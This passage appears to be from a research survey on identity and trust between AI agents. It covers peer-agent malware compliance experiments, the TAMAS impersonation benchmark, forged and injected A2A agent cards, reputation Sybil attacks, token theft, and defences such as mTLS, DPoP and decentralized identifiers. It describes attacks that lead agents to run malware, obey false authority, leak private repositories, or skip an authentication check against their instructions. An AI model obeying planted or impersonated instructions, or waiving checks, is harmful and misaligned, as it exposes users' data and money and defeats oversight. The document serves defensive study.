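| A document | 15 of 18 | 63 of 108 |
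| A peer agent | 18 of 18 | 88 of 108 |

Llama 4 refused every request to run malware that came from the user or from documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused every such request from documents. All three ran the malware when a peer agent asked. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and apply weaker rules to them than to people.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the 100% figure means that each model complied at least once in as many as 18 attempts. The combinations show a smaller difference between the user and the peer, and its direction varies. Claude 4 Opus ran the malware for two of the six versions when the user asked and five when a peer did, but DeepSeek-R1 ran it for all six when the user asked and four when a peer did.

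A more serious problem is that the requests differed. The user's message and the document added wording that pressed the model to act at once, while the peer passed on only the command. A model trained to notice manipulation might have refused because of the pressure, and complied with the peer because there was none. The second agent's instructions also told it that other agents would call on it to complete operations, so obeying them was its job. To isolate the effect of the sender, the researchers would have needed a user to send the same bare command to an agent with the same instructions.

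A follow-up test by Lupinacci and colleagues suggests that a model's compliance depends on its tools as well as on who sends the request. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash a tool that could only check whether another computer was reachable. All three models still tried to pass harmful commands through the tool when the request came from the user or a document. When it came from a peer agent, they extracted the computer's address and ignored the rest. With a more capable tool, all three complied with the peer again. The researchers describe this pattern as "capability implies permission", meaning that the models tended to do whatever their tools made possible.

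TAMAS contains another piece of evidence against the idea that agents generally defer to each other. Kavathekar and colleagues tried an attack in which a hostile agent could influence the other agents only through persuasive language. The attack failed with every model and framework they tested, and they left it out of the main benchmark.

### Newer models and displayed labels

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the malware experiment on newer models. The closest later work, *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), studies a lead agent that divides work among four helpers. The lead agent sees a label for each helper, such as the model it runs on, whether that model is top-tier or cheaper, and whether it comes from the lead agent's own model family. One helper has a harmful goal. The attacker can change that helper's label or what it reads, but not the surrounding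 software. The researchers ran 1,890 tasks with eight lead models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3.

The lead agent obtained the harmful helper's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were reversed. Reversing the labels had a smaller effect on the action taken, which the harmful answer determined in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed labels. The labels may not account for all of these differences, because the set of models behind them also changes in the examples that Mao and colleagues print.

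Even when another helper contradicted the harmful answer, lead agents still acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average, with a range of 48% to 100% across combinations of model and software. Asking all four helpers did not solve the problem. When one of them recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

Zhu and colleagues found that naming the source of a message did not uniformly raise the rate at which three models chose a protected action, such as a payment. Names and labels still influence newer models, but how much depends on the model, the kind of label and the software around the model.

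### Claims of authority in the TAMAS benchmark

TAMAS uses "impersonation" to mean adding a sentence to the user's request that falsely attributes the request to someone important, such as an administrator or a senior editor. This differs from what happened to Ash, because no agent pretends to be another agent and no account changes its name. In one example, the attacker claimed to be a member of a compliance board and asked a hospital's agents to remove an allergic reaction from a patient's report. The manager agent never questioned the claim and began working out which colleague could make the change.

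The benchmark has one team of four agents in each of five fields: news, education, finance, healthcare and law. Each team faces ten impersonation attempts, so each model is tested on 50 attempts in each arrangement. Kavathekar and colleagues sort the outcomes into immediate refusal, refusal partway through, failure without a refusal, and success for the attacker. They count an impersonation attempt as a success when an agent's call to the harmful tool appears in the logs. The tools are simulated, so nothing is really deleted or published.

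The table gives the attacker's success rate for some of the ten models. In the "central" arrangements, one agent plans and delegates the work. Kavathekar and colleagues did not run the Gemini models in CrewAI because of compatibility problems.

| Model | AutoGen, central | AutoGen, fixed turns | AutoGen, handoffs | CrewAI, central | CrewAI, decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 88% | 92% | 64% | 46% |
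| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 98% | 94% | 74% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90% | 54% | 52% | – | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 80% | 92% | 94% | 88% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 94% | 92% | 6% | 24% |

The same model can behave very differently in different software. Across the seven models that ran in both frameworks, the attacker succeeded in 81% to 91% of attempts in the AutoGen arrangements, compared with 67% and 61% in the two CrewAI ones. Kavathekar and colleagues suggest that CrewAI is generally safer because it assigns tasks to agents at the start instead of during the work. But much of the difference comes from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which refused almost everything in CrewAI. Without it, the gap between the two central arrangements falls from 14 percentage points to 3.

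These rates do not measure how persuasive the false claim was, because the benchmark did not test the same harmful requests without it. The closest comparison is with another of its attacks, in which the attacker simply orders the agents to drop their task and use a harmful tool. Averaged over the ten models, the plain order worked about as often as the claim of authority in two of the AutoGen arrangements (82% against 78%, and 79% against 80%), but less often in the one with handoffs (68% against 82%). The two attacks used different harmful tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive. It is consistent with the claim of authority increasing compliance in some settings, and with much of the compliance happening anyway.

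The models tested in TAMAS are also several generations old, so its results are better evidence that the framework matters than of how a current model would respond to an invented administrator.

### Identity supplied by the platform

The simplest defence is to take the sender's identity from the system that delivers the message and ignore any name inside it. Shapira and colleagues propose storing the owner's fixed Discord ID in the agent's permanent instructions, so that the agent can check it in every channel. They did not test this, and they warn that it would be harder across several platforms, some of which may have no stable ID.

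An ID check is also more secure if software outside the agent compares the IDs before the message reaches the model, because persuading the model would not change the result. Without such a check, an impostor who fooled Ash once could ask it to replace the stored ID, since Ash could edit its own instructions.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

Markers between messages are meant to separate a user's instructions from text that the model should only read. Edelman and colleagues describe several attempts to make this boundary clearer, such as attaching a role to every piece of text, leaving gaps between messages, or feeding each role to the model in a separate stream. The developers report that these methods make models more resistant to planted instructions, but they did not test the methods against imitation markers.

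Training has so far protected models mainly against the kind of attack they trained on. Edelman and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to ignore misleading content and another to ignore imitation markers. Each copy did very well on new examples of the attack it had trained on. But the copy trained on markers gained no resistance to misleading content, and the copy trained on content improved only slightly on a few kinds of imitation markers, reaching at most 36.2% accuracy. It did not improve on imitations of Qwen's own format.

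A detector that reads the model's internal activity worked better. It estimates which text the model is treating as a tool's output and raises an alarm if this doesn't match the software's existing record of which text came from a tool. In tests on new cases, it separated attacks from clean conversations almost perfectly, and it added very little computation. Asking the model who had sent each passage was less robust, because an attacker could include an instruction to give the wrong answer.

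The detector requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model over the internet would depend on the provider to run the detector. It also detects only confusion about roles. If a hijacked planner sends a harmful request through the correct channel, the model classifies the channel correctly and the detector does not flag the request.

### Treating a peer's output as untrusted

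A receiving agent can also assume that any agent it works with might be wrong or hijacked. Mao and colleagues tested three ways to limit the influence of labels: hiding them, proving they are genuine, and requiring a check before any change to the workspace. They used one lead model, Minimax-M3, in three software environments. The table shows their end-of-task harm score (higher is worse) and the average time per task.

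| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 (153 s) | 16.7 (285 s) | 20.6 (132 s) |
| Hide the labels | 18.1 (270 s) | 14.4 (287 s) | 22.1 (160 s) |
| Prove the labels genuine | 24.1 (266 s) | 16.9 (269 s) | 23.4 (139 s) |
| Check before acting | 17.3 (341 s) | 17.7 (370 s) | 21.6 (187 s) |

Mao and colleagues favour hiding the labels, which improved 20 of the 24 scores they compared. In particular, the lead agent overlooked fewer risks. But final harm fell in only one of the three environments and rose slightly in the other two. Proving the labels genuine increased harm in all three, because the harmful helper kept its label and the proof made it more convincing.

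The mandatory check more than doubled the time per task in OpenCode and did little to reduce harm. It was least useful in OpenClaw, where the lead agent received a safer answer to compare in only 20.0% of tasks. The timing of the correction seems to matter a great deal. In tasks where all four helpers replied and one contradicted another, the risk spread in 13.4% of cases when the lead agent corrected itself before the first action, and in 56.5% when it corrected itself afterwards.

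Limiting what an agent can do works even when it trusts the wrong agent. The tool that could only check whether a computer was reachable stopped the peer's malware in all three models, although it did not stop the same request from a user or a document. Lupinacci and colleagues propose adding a program that intercepts every tool call and analyses the command before it runs. They have not yet measured how much this would catch or how much it would slow the agents down. In the reimbursement example, a payment tool that can pay only approved claims, up to a fixed amount, would limit the loss from a forged planner even if the finance agent believed its name.

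## Agent cards, registries and reputation

In the reimbursement example, one company ran all three programs and could decide in advance which to trust. Suppose the $100 receipt is in Japanese and the planning agent needs it translated. The planner must now find a translation agent that another company runs, and decide from that agent's description whether to send it the employee's receipt.

### How an agent meets a stranger

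Under A2A, that description is the agent card, a file the translation company writes about its own agent. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a developers' guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, sets out how two agents meet. In outline:

1. *Fetch the card.* The planner downloads it from a fixed location on the translation company's website. It can also get a card from a catalogue or from its own configuration files.
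2. *Choose a provider.* The planner's software passes the text of the card to its language model, together with any competitors' cards, and the model picks one.
3. *Connect.* The card lists the addresses where the agent accepts work, in order of preference. The planner takes the first one whose message format it supports and presents any credentials the card requires.
4. *Send the task.* The planner sends the receipt. It usually gets back a task number, followed by status updates and the translation.

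The planner never sees the other agent's model, tools or memory. Before it sends the receipt, its only information about that agent may be the card.

Version 1.0 of the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol became final on 12 March 2026. Its agent card has 14 fields, eight of them compulsory, according to *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026). The table groups the fields using the descriptions in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*.

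| Field | Contents | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, description | Free text about the agent | Yes |
| Skills | What the agent offers, with a description and keywords for each skill | Yes |
| Supported interfaces | Addresses, message formats and protocol versions | Yes |
| Version, capabilities | The agent's version and the protocol features it supports | Yes |
| Default input and output modes | The kinds of data it accepts and returns | Yes |
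| Provider | The name and website of the organisation | No |
| Security schemes, security requirements | How clients must authenticate | No |
| Signatures | Digital signatures over the card | No |
| Documentation link, icon link | Further information and a logo | No |

A card can therefore meet the standard without being signed, requiring clients to authenticate, or naming the organisation responsible for the agent. The security fields mainly protect the translation agent from unknown clients and do little for the planner. The encrypted web connection confirms only that the planner has reached the domain it requested.

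The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* lists signed cards as a feature of version 1.0 and says their purpose is to verify identity. Ghumare claims more narrowly that a valid signature shows nobody has altered the card since the holder of a certain key signed it, and that the client must decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind that key.

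Checking signatures is also optional. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the specification recommends that clients verify a signature when there is one. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to turn on card signing and verification separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. As with email, a client that accepts unsigned cards won't detect that an attacker has altered a signed card and deleted the signature.

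### False identities and false descriptions

A card can misstate who runs the agent. Habler, Huang and colleagues described this attack in *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol* (2025), in the month Google released the protocol. The attacker registers a domain that resembles the translation company's and publishes a forged card there. A planner that trusts the card sends the receipt to the attacker. In a variant that Ghumare describes, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address where work is sent. The planner can detect either forgery if it already knows the real company's domain or public key.

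That knowledge doesn't protect against a company that publishes a card under its own name and lies about what its agent can do. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) examined how much harm an attacker could do while obeying every rule in version 1.0, with all the optional safeguards turned on, including signing. They used language models to convert the specification into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched the map for paths that violated the protocol's own security goals. Expert review rejected about a quarter of the candidates, leaving eleven weaknesses.

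One problem is that nobody verifies the skills listed on an agent card. A dishonest company can advertise expert translation of financial documents, sign the card correctly, collect confidential receipts and return invented translations. None of this causes a protocol error. Problems like this are design flaws rather than observed attacks, so they do not show how often anyone exploits them.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that an independent body test an agent and sign the entry for each skill. In their formal model of card selection, the attack worked even with signed cards, but stopped working once they added this attestation. The client would have to get the testing body's public key from its own configuration, because a forger can put a link to his own key in the card, and the standard does not specify which signing keys a client should trust. Even a genuine attestation would cover only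 what the agent could do when it was tested, not what it does with the receipt.

### Telling the genuine card from ten copies

In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models recognise a forged identity. They gave a model eleven cards for what appeared to be the same agent. One was genuine, and the other ten were lookalikes with small changes to the names or other details. The attack counted as a success if the model failed to identify the genuine card.

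Averaged over the tested models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Grok 4, the attack succeeded in 82.0% of trials with travel agents, 81.6% in healthcare and 82.8% in finance. With one genuine card among eleven, random guessing would fail 91% of the time, so the models did a little better than chance. The test as described did not give them the company's real domain or key, and without either, even a careful human reader might not know which card was the original. The result is good evidence that a client cannot establish identity by reading cards, but it does not estimate how often spoofing would succeed against a client that checks domains, or one that sees a single forgery rather than ten.

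In the benchmark's separate test of false descriptions, Li and colleagues placed one agent with hidden functions in a team built from the A2A project's own sample code, where every agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team never noticed, and its score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. Sample code is not a hardened product, and these models are now old, but a newer model would face the same difficulty if the software didn't compare an agent's actions with the description on its card.

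### The cards on the public web

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for agent cards that real organisations had published. They requested a card at the standard location from each of 36.1 million registered domains in a public index of the web and found 310 valid ones, or about one per 116,000 domains.

The true number of A2A agents is certainly higher. The search could not find agents that companies list only in private catalogues or configuration files. It also accepted only cards with all eight fields that version 1.0 requires, so it would have rejected many in the older format, which had a single address instead of the list of interfaces.

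Two people independently read every card and labelled it benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 of the 310 cards, and all ten disagreements were between benign and suspicious. After discussion, the final count was 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious. The malicious card was for a cryptocurrency agent, and amid ordinary marketing its description included an instruction to put the agent first whenever recommending agents of that kind. This was an attempt to rig the choice of provider, which is much less serious than stealing data.

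The labels describe only the text of the cards. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues did not send tasks to the agents, so an agent with a modest, well-written card could still misuse whatever it receives. The readers also did not check who had published each card, so a perfect copy of a reputable company's card would probably have passed as benign. Some of the 27 suspicious cards may be boastful ones from honest companies. The survey suggests that open manipulation in card text was rare among the few public cards that existed in 2026, but it does not show how many of the agents were dishonest.

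The survey does not report how many of the 310 cards were signed, and nobody else seems to have published that figure. It would show whether clients could already refuse unsigned cards without losing access to too many agents.

### Screening cards before use

The same researchers built SECCARD, a filter that examines a card before the planner's model reads it. It first checks that the required fields are present, then applies fixed rules to look for signs such as invisible characters, suspicious links, unusually long descriptions, and skills that do not fit the agent's stated purpose. Finally, a separate language model judges the meaning of the text. This judge has no tools or memory, so a card that manipulates it can only make it return the wrong verdict.

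To test the judge, the researchers took 60 benign cards from the survey and made ten altered copies of each, one for each type of attack they had identified. The attacks included exaggerated performance claims, misleading skills, and combinations of skills that are harmless separately but harmful together. They also had a model write 260 hostile cards from scratch. They compared nine models as judges, five of which appear below.

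| Judge | Attacks caught in altered real cards | Unaltered originals wrongly flagged | Survey: suspicious or malicious cards caught | Survey: benign cards wrongly flagged | Attacks caught in synthetic cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 1.7% | 89.3% | 5.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 5.0% | 96.4% | 25.9% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 15.0% | 100% | 45.7% | 81.9% |
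| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 0.7% | 70.8% |
| Mistral Nemo | 33.7% | 5.0% | 96.4% | 14.9% | 25.8% |

GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of attacks with 1.7% false alarms in its headline result, but that 1.7% is one card out of 60. Those 60 benign cards also seem to have been easier than the rest. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly flagged 5.0% of them but 25.9% of all the benign cards in the survey, a larger gap than random sampling would plausibly produce. GPT-5.5's false-alarm rate across the whole survey, 5.0%, is therefore a safer guide. In the survey, 14 of its 39 alarms were about benign cards, so a company that rejected every flagged card would turn away a fair number of honest providers.

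Scores on the synthetic cards ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%, depending on the judge. That test contained no benign cards, so a judge that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Exaggerated claims were among the attacks on which the judges differed sharply. In the altered real cards, GPT-5.5 caught all 60 examples and Claude Opus 4.8 caught 75%, but Phi-4, a smaller model, caught only 17%. Ordinary advertising is full of such claims, so it is unclear how exaggerated a claim should be before a filter flags it.

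A real attacker could rewrite a card after seeing it fail, but none of these attackers did. The experiments also measured only whether the judge detected the attack, not whether the attack would have worked on a planner without the filter.

### Registries and names

A card at a fixed location is useful only to a planner that already knows which website to visit. A registry is a catalogue that agents can search, for example to find every agent that offers Japanese translation. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* describes registries for a single team or company as well as public marketplaces. However, A2A defines no standard way to query a registry, and according to Ghumare this was still the case in August 2026. The protocol also gives skills no fixed meanings, so matching a job to an agent requires a language model or the company's own rules.

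The timing of the search affects security. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, distinguishes looking up agents before a task begins from looking them up during it. A company that chooses its translation provider in advance can have an employee check the domain and write it into the planner's configuration. A planner that searches during the task can use providers nobody has thought of, but it may pick a lookalike without a human checking the choice.

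Naming services address a smaller problem, finding the right address for a known name. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* describes proposals to put a short record in DNS, the directory that email systems also rely on. The record would list where to find a company's agent and which protocol to use. The card would then describe the agent, and the client would handle trust as a separate step. This works well only for someone who starts with the correct name, because a lookalike name will return a valid record for the lookalike.

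*Beyond DNS* (2025) proposes the NANDA index, a registry system that would store more evidence. The index contains very little and points to a separate file of signed facts about each agent, which can include claims that an outside auditor has checked. The addresses in the file expire after five minutes to six hours, so that clients don't keep using old ones. The design also aims to revoke a false or outdated credential in under a second, but these figures are design goals rather than measurements.

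A registry's operator can exclude lookalike names and remove dishonest agents. But clients that trust the registry will also accept its false entries, which makes it worth attacking, as the certificate authority DigiNotar was.

A registry also records who published each entry, although agents often ignore this information. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, studied software package registries, where a publisher can falsely claim in its own entry that a competitor's product has been abandoned. They built a check that uses the publisher's identity to flag claims about somebody else's package. When used to keep agents away from flagged entries, the check stopped 130 of 131 attacks that would otherwise have worked and changed none of 348 honest choices. An agent registry could use the same check to flag cards that disparage competitors. The check does not catch a company's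 false claims about itself, which are the most common kind on agent cards.

### Reputation scores and invented reviewers

If the planner cannot verify a translation company's claims, it can ask how earlier customers fared. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, defines three public registries for this purpose. One gives each agent an identifier, one records feedback from its clients, and one records checks by outside validators. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, describes the standard as still under review in early 2026, with limited use on the blockchain.

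One person can distort any such score by posing as many customers. This is a Sybil attack, which the computer scientist John Douceur described in 2002. He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a system can prevent it only under unrealistic assumptions about its participants' resources. Agents make the problem worse because they are easy to copy, and an operator can open new blockchain addresses at almost no cost.

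Suppose a poor translation agent has ten honest reviews that average 2 out of 5, while a good competitor has twenty that average 4.5. The operator of the poor agent creates *k* false customers, each of which gives it a 5. Its average becomes (20 + 5*k*) / (10 + *k*):

| False reviews | Poor agent's average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 4.0 |
| 51 | 4.51 |

With 51 false customers, the worse agent ranks first. In general, an agent with *n* honest reviews averaging *m* needs more than *n*(*t* − *m*)/(5 − *t*) perfect reviews to beat a target score *t*. The number of false reviews needed grows in proportion to the number of honest ones, so honest reviews offer some protection. An agent with no reviews needs only one false review to score 5.

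The attacker needs fewer false reviews if it also damages the competitor's score. Four false reviews of 1 out of 5 lower the competitor's average from 4.5 to 3.9, after which the poor agent can overtake it with 20 false reviews instead of 51. Replacing the average with the median, the middle score, would not help here. The median resists a small number of false reviews, but the attacker controls it completely once they outnumber the honest ones. Eleven false reviews would raise the poor agent's median to 5.

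The attack pays if it costs less than the operator can gain from it, so most defences try to raise the cost:

- *A charge for each identity.* If opening an account costs one cent, 51 false customers cost 51 cents. At $10 each they cost $510, which is too much for stealing one $100 payment. But the operator can use the same 51 accounts to promote ten different agents, which brings the cost down to $51 per agent. The charge also falls on honest newcomers.
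- *Reviews only from paying customers.* This sounds stronger than it is, because the operator can pay itself. If each false customer buys a $100 translation and the platform keeps 1%, all 51 reviews cost $51 in fees, and the rest of the money comes back. ERC-8183, a related draft that Mao, Wang and colleagues discuss, holds the payment until an evaluator accepts the work. This helps only if the evaluator is independent of both sides.
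- *Less weight for unknown reviewers.* If each new account counts for a hundredth of an established one, the 51 false reviews raise the poor agent's average only from 2.0 to about 2.1. The operator can respond by creating accounts early and letting them build up a history.
- *Reviews from chosen sources only.* The planner's company might count only reviews from firms it already deals with. Inventing customers then achieves nothing, and the operator has to corrupt or hack a real one. ERC-8004 takes this approach: a client that asks its reputation registry for a summary must specify whose feedback to include.

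The last method is the most secure, but it brings back part of the original problem. A planner looking for a Japanese translator may find that none of the firms it trusts has ever used one.

Even an honest score reflects only past work, and the agent behind it can change. The operator of a well-reviewed agent can replace its model with a cheaper one, or sell the account, without changing the card or the score. An agent can also do a hundred small jobs honestly and then cheat on a large one. An agent whose score has collapsed can return under a new name, and it benefits from doing so unless new identities are trusted no more than its old one.

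## Cryptographic identity for agents

A registry entry or reputation score is useful only while it is linked to the right agent. Companies usually link it through a secret that the agent uses when it connects. How well this prevents impersonation depends on whether the agent sends the secret itself or a value computed with it.

### Shared passwords and copied keys

The quickest way to let an agent use an account is to give it the password. NIST warned in August 2026 that people commonly do this with both personal and company accounts. The service then cannot tell the agent from its user. If the planner files a false claim with the employee's password, the company's log lists her as the filer. She could also file a false claim herself and blame the planner. NIST points out that running the agent under her user account on her laptop causes the same confusion. Doing so also lets the agent open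 everything she can.

Giving the agent its own API key or bearer token distinguishes it from the employee, but anyone who copies the credential can pose as the agent. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reviews five incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which attackers stole or misused such credentials. In one of them, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malware used AI tools already installed there to search for secrets stored in files that any local program could read.

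In another incident, someone planted instructions in a public GitHub issue, and an agent that read the issue copied the contents of private repositories into a public page. Nobody stole the agent's token, which covered every repository its user could reach. Tying tokens to well-protected keys would have kept the Nx thieves from using them on their own machines, but it would not have stopped the GitHub agent, which was the genuine holder of its token and needed narrower permissions.

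Static secrets are still the norm in agent software. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to tools. It found that 53% relied on static API keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, the standard system for granting limited access. Another survey found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, of which 2,117 were valid. Both counts come from companies that sell credential security and cover public code, which may differ from what large companies run internally.

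### How a running program gets a certificate

A company can avoid storing a lasting secret with the agent at all. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a set of standards for identifying running programs, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Suppose the finance agent starts in a container, an isolated package of software, on one of the company's servers. It gets an identity as follows:

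1. *SPIRE checks the machine.* A small SPIRE program on the machine proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is running on. It may use a signed document from the cloud provider or a key in the machine's security chip.
2. *SPIRE checks the process.* The finance agent asks the local SPIRE program for an identity without presenting any password. The local program asks the operating system which process made the request, then looks up facts about it, such as its user account and the container image it started from.
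3. *SPIRE matches the facts to a rule.* An administrator has already registered a rule, for instance that a process from the approved finance image may use the name "finance-agent".
4. *The central server signs a certificate.* The certificate links that name to a new public key. The finance agent receives the certificate and the matching private key, which by default last an hour. SPIRE replaces them before they expire.

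A thief who finds yesterday's key in a backup therefore gains nothing, and there is no API key in a configuration file to steal. The operating system identifies the finance agent, so the agent doesn't need one secret to request another.

The company now relies on the people and software that check agents' identities. An administrator of the machine can make another process look like the finance agent. An intruder who controls the central server can create a certificate for any agent in the company, much as DigiNotar's intruders did for websites. A careless rule can give the finance agent's name to every program on the machine, which lets any of them impersonate it.

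The certificate also gives little information about the language model inside the container. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) proposes binding each agent's identity to a signature over its current code and model, and rechecking that identity at every critical operation. This could expose an operator who swaps in a cheaper model, but it would not detect a change in behaviour caused by a document the agent has just read.

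Several copies of an agent can share one of these names. The draft architecture for WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), an effort to standardise such identities across systems, defines a workload as software that runs for a specific purpose, possibly as several instances (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026). Ten copies of the finance agent could therefore hold ten different keys under one name. The shared name is enough for the payment tool to decide whether finance agents may pay, but to find out which copy paid twice, the company must also record which certificate each copy used.

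### Why a copied token fails

When the planner connects to the finance agent, each can present its certificate to the other. This is mutual TLS, a two-way version of the check a browser makes on a website. Each side confirms that an authority it trusts signed the other's certificate, that the certificate has not expired, and that the name is one it expects. Each then signs a record of the connection's opening messages with its private key.

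The record contains nonces from both sides, which prevents replay. It also contains the values both sides use to compute their encryption keys. An intruder who opens a separate connection to each side will have two different records, and a signature on one will not verify against the other. This defeats the relay attack that Lowe found in the Needham-Schroeder protocol.

Mutual TLS protects only a single connection, and many requests cross several. For example, a company may run a gateway that ends the planner's encrypted connection, inspects the request and opens a new connection to the payment service. A method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) protects the access token itself:

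1. The finance agent creates a key pair and sends the public key when it asks for a token. The server that issues the token writes a hash of the public key into it.
2. With every request, the agent sends the token and a short signed proof. The proof contains the request's web address and type, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
3. The payment service checks the signature, and checks that the signing key matches the hash in the token. It also checks that the proof is recent, unused and meant for this address.

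Someone who copies the token from a log cannot produce the proof. If they also copy a proof, they can use it only at the same address and for a short time, and the service can reject the reused proof by remembering the unique numbers it has already seen. NIST notes that this mitigates many kinds of token theft.

The standard proof, however, does not cover the body of the request, so a compromised gateway could change a $100 payment to $900 and forward the rest intact. A service that needs protection from its own gateways must have the agent sign the payment details too. The proof also may not stop malware on the agent's machine, which can use the private key without copying anything.

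### Tokens that name both the person and the agent

A certificate shows that the finance agent is calling, but not on whose behalf. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) observe that an agent's actions often can't be distinguished from its user's, and they recommend replacing this impersonation with delegated authority. An OAuth extension for this, called token exchange, produces a token with a *subject*, the person for whom the work is done, and an *actor*, the program doing it.

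To get such a token, the finance agent presents the planner's token and its own credential to the company's token server. The server checks both and issues a new token, which should allow less than the old one. Suppose the receipt is in yen, and the finance agent asks another company's agent to convert the amount. The tokens might look like this:

| Holder | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actors | Permission |
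|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Employee | Planner | None | Claim travel expenses up to $500 |
| Finance agent | Employee | Finance agent | Planner | Claim $100 for this receipt |
| Currency agent | Employee | Currency agent | Finance agent, planner | Read the amount and date on this receipt |

Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles one step of delegation well, but that no deployed standard verifies a chain of several steps. Part of the difficulty is that the history in the last row is second-hand, since the token server signs the whole list and the planner signs none of it. Under the token exchange standard, earlier actors are therefore informational only, and receivers must ignore them when deciding on access.

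This is harder across company boundaries. The currency company would have to trust the first company's token server and, in a longer chain, servers at companies it has never dealt with. It would also need to confirm that each permission is narrower than the one before. That is easy for $100 and $500, but two companies may describe "read this receipt" in unrelated terms. Otsuka and colleagues point out that nothing maps OAuth permissions to agents' skills. If the employee withdraws her request, somebody also has to cancel every token derived from it.

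One partial remedy is the Transaction Token, defined in an emerging specification, which carries the details of the original request along a chain of calls. NIST says it is meant to ensure that authority shrinks as agents pass it on. Another possibility is to ask a person to confirm each step. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with autonomous agents, and NIST warns that people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading them.

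A more thorough solution would have each agent sign its own link in the chain, so that the last receiver could check every step without relying on a single server's record. But the receiver would then see the whole chain, including the names of agents and companies that the employee's company might want to keep private.

### Identifiers that do not depend on one company

The systems above work best when one organisation runs the central server. Companies that share no such server could use decentralized identifiers (DIDs) instead. A DID is a name that an agent or its operator creates without asking a registration authority. It points to a document, often stored on a blockchain or similar shared ledger, that contains the agent's public keys. Because anyone can create a DID, it shows only that the same key holder has returned.

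A verifiable credential is a statement about an agent, signed by an issuer. For example, a company might sign the statement "this agent works for our finance department". To use the credential, the agent signs it together with a nonce from the receiver. The receiver then checks the agent's signature, the issuer's signature, and whether it trusts that issuer to make that claim.

In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) built a credential system for two simulated organisations with two agents each. A new agent started with a basic credential that only its own organisation could check. It used this to obtain a fuller credential from an issuing agent, then presented that one to the other organisation's agent over the A2A protocol.

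Ordinary code computed and checked the signatures, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o generations of language models chose the next step. GPT-4.1 completed nearly all runs in one software framework and in the exchange between organisations, but few in the other framework, although the instructions were largely the same. Agents did not retain data they had received, or waited indefinitely after authenticating. Models also misspelled or dropped fields when copying credentials, which made the signatures invalid.

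Most of these errors only made a genuine agent fail. But in one of more than 800 runs, an agent failed to authenticate, and the two agents agreed that a check in one direction was enough. The issuing agent then went ahead with the credential, against its instructions. Nobody was attacking the system, so this single case is weak evidence of how often a determined impostor could talk an agent out of a check. The researchers plan to move the sequence of steps into ordinary code and let the model decide only when to start a conversation and what to disclose. That division seems right, for the same reason that the payment tool should check signatures itself.

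*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) implements the sequence and adds a test of the agent's current condition. Each agent has an everyday key for signing and a separate administrative key that can replace it. Before signing a credential, an issuer tests the agent's claims, for example by looking for a watermark that identifies the language model and by calling the tools the agent claims to have.

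When two agents meet, the receiver first checks the other agent's DID and credentials. It then sets a small task, such as summarising a text and computing its hash, to see whether the other agent is online and its tools work. If the agents have already been talking, each also computes a hash of the conversation so far, and the receiver compares the two. If the hashes differ, one side has lost or changed part of the history.

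Xu and colleagues tested the system on a trial version of the Ethereum blockchain:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Registering one agent | 15.37 seconds and an estimated $0.88 |
| Checking identity | About 6.5 seconds |
| Complete check, including the task and conversation | About 13.5 seconds |
| Completed checks per second, one pair of agents | 0.07 |
| Completed checks per second, 50 pairs at once | 3.25 |

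The total time hardly changed between one pair and fifty, because the agents spent most of it waiting for the blockchain and the language model. Fifty pairs is far fewer than the millions of agents the researchers have in mind. A wait of 13.5 seconds may be acceptable before a contract but not before each of a hundred small jobs. Registration costs also add up for agents that exist for a single task, at about $880 per thousand agents.

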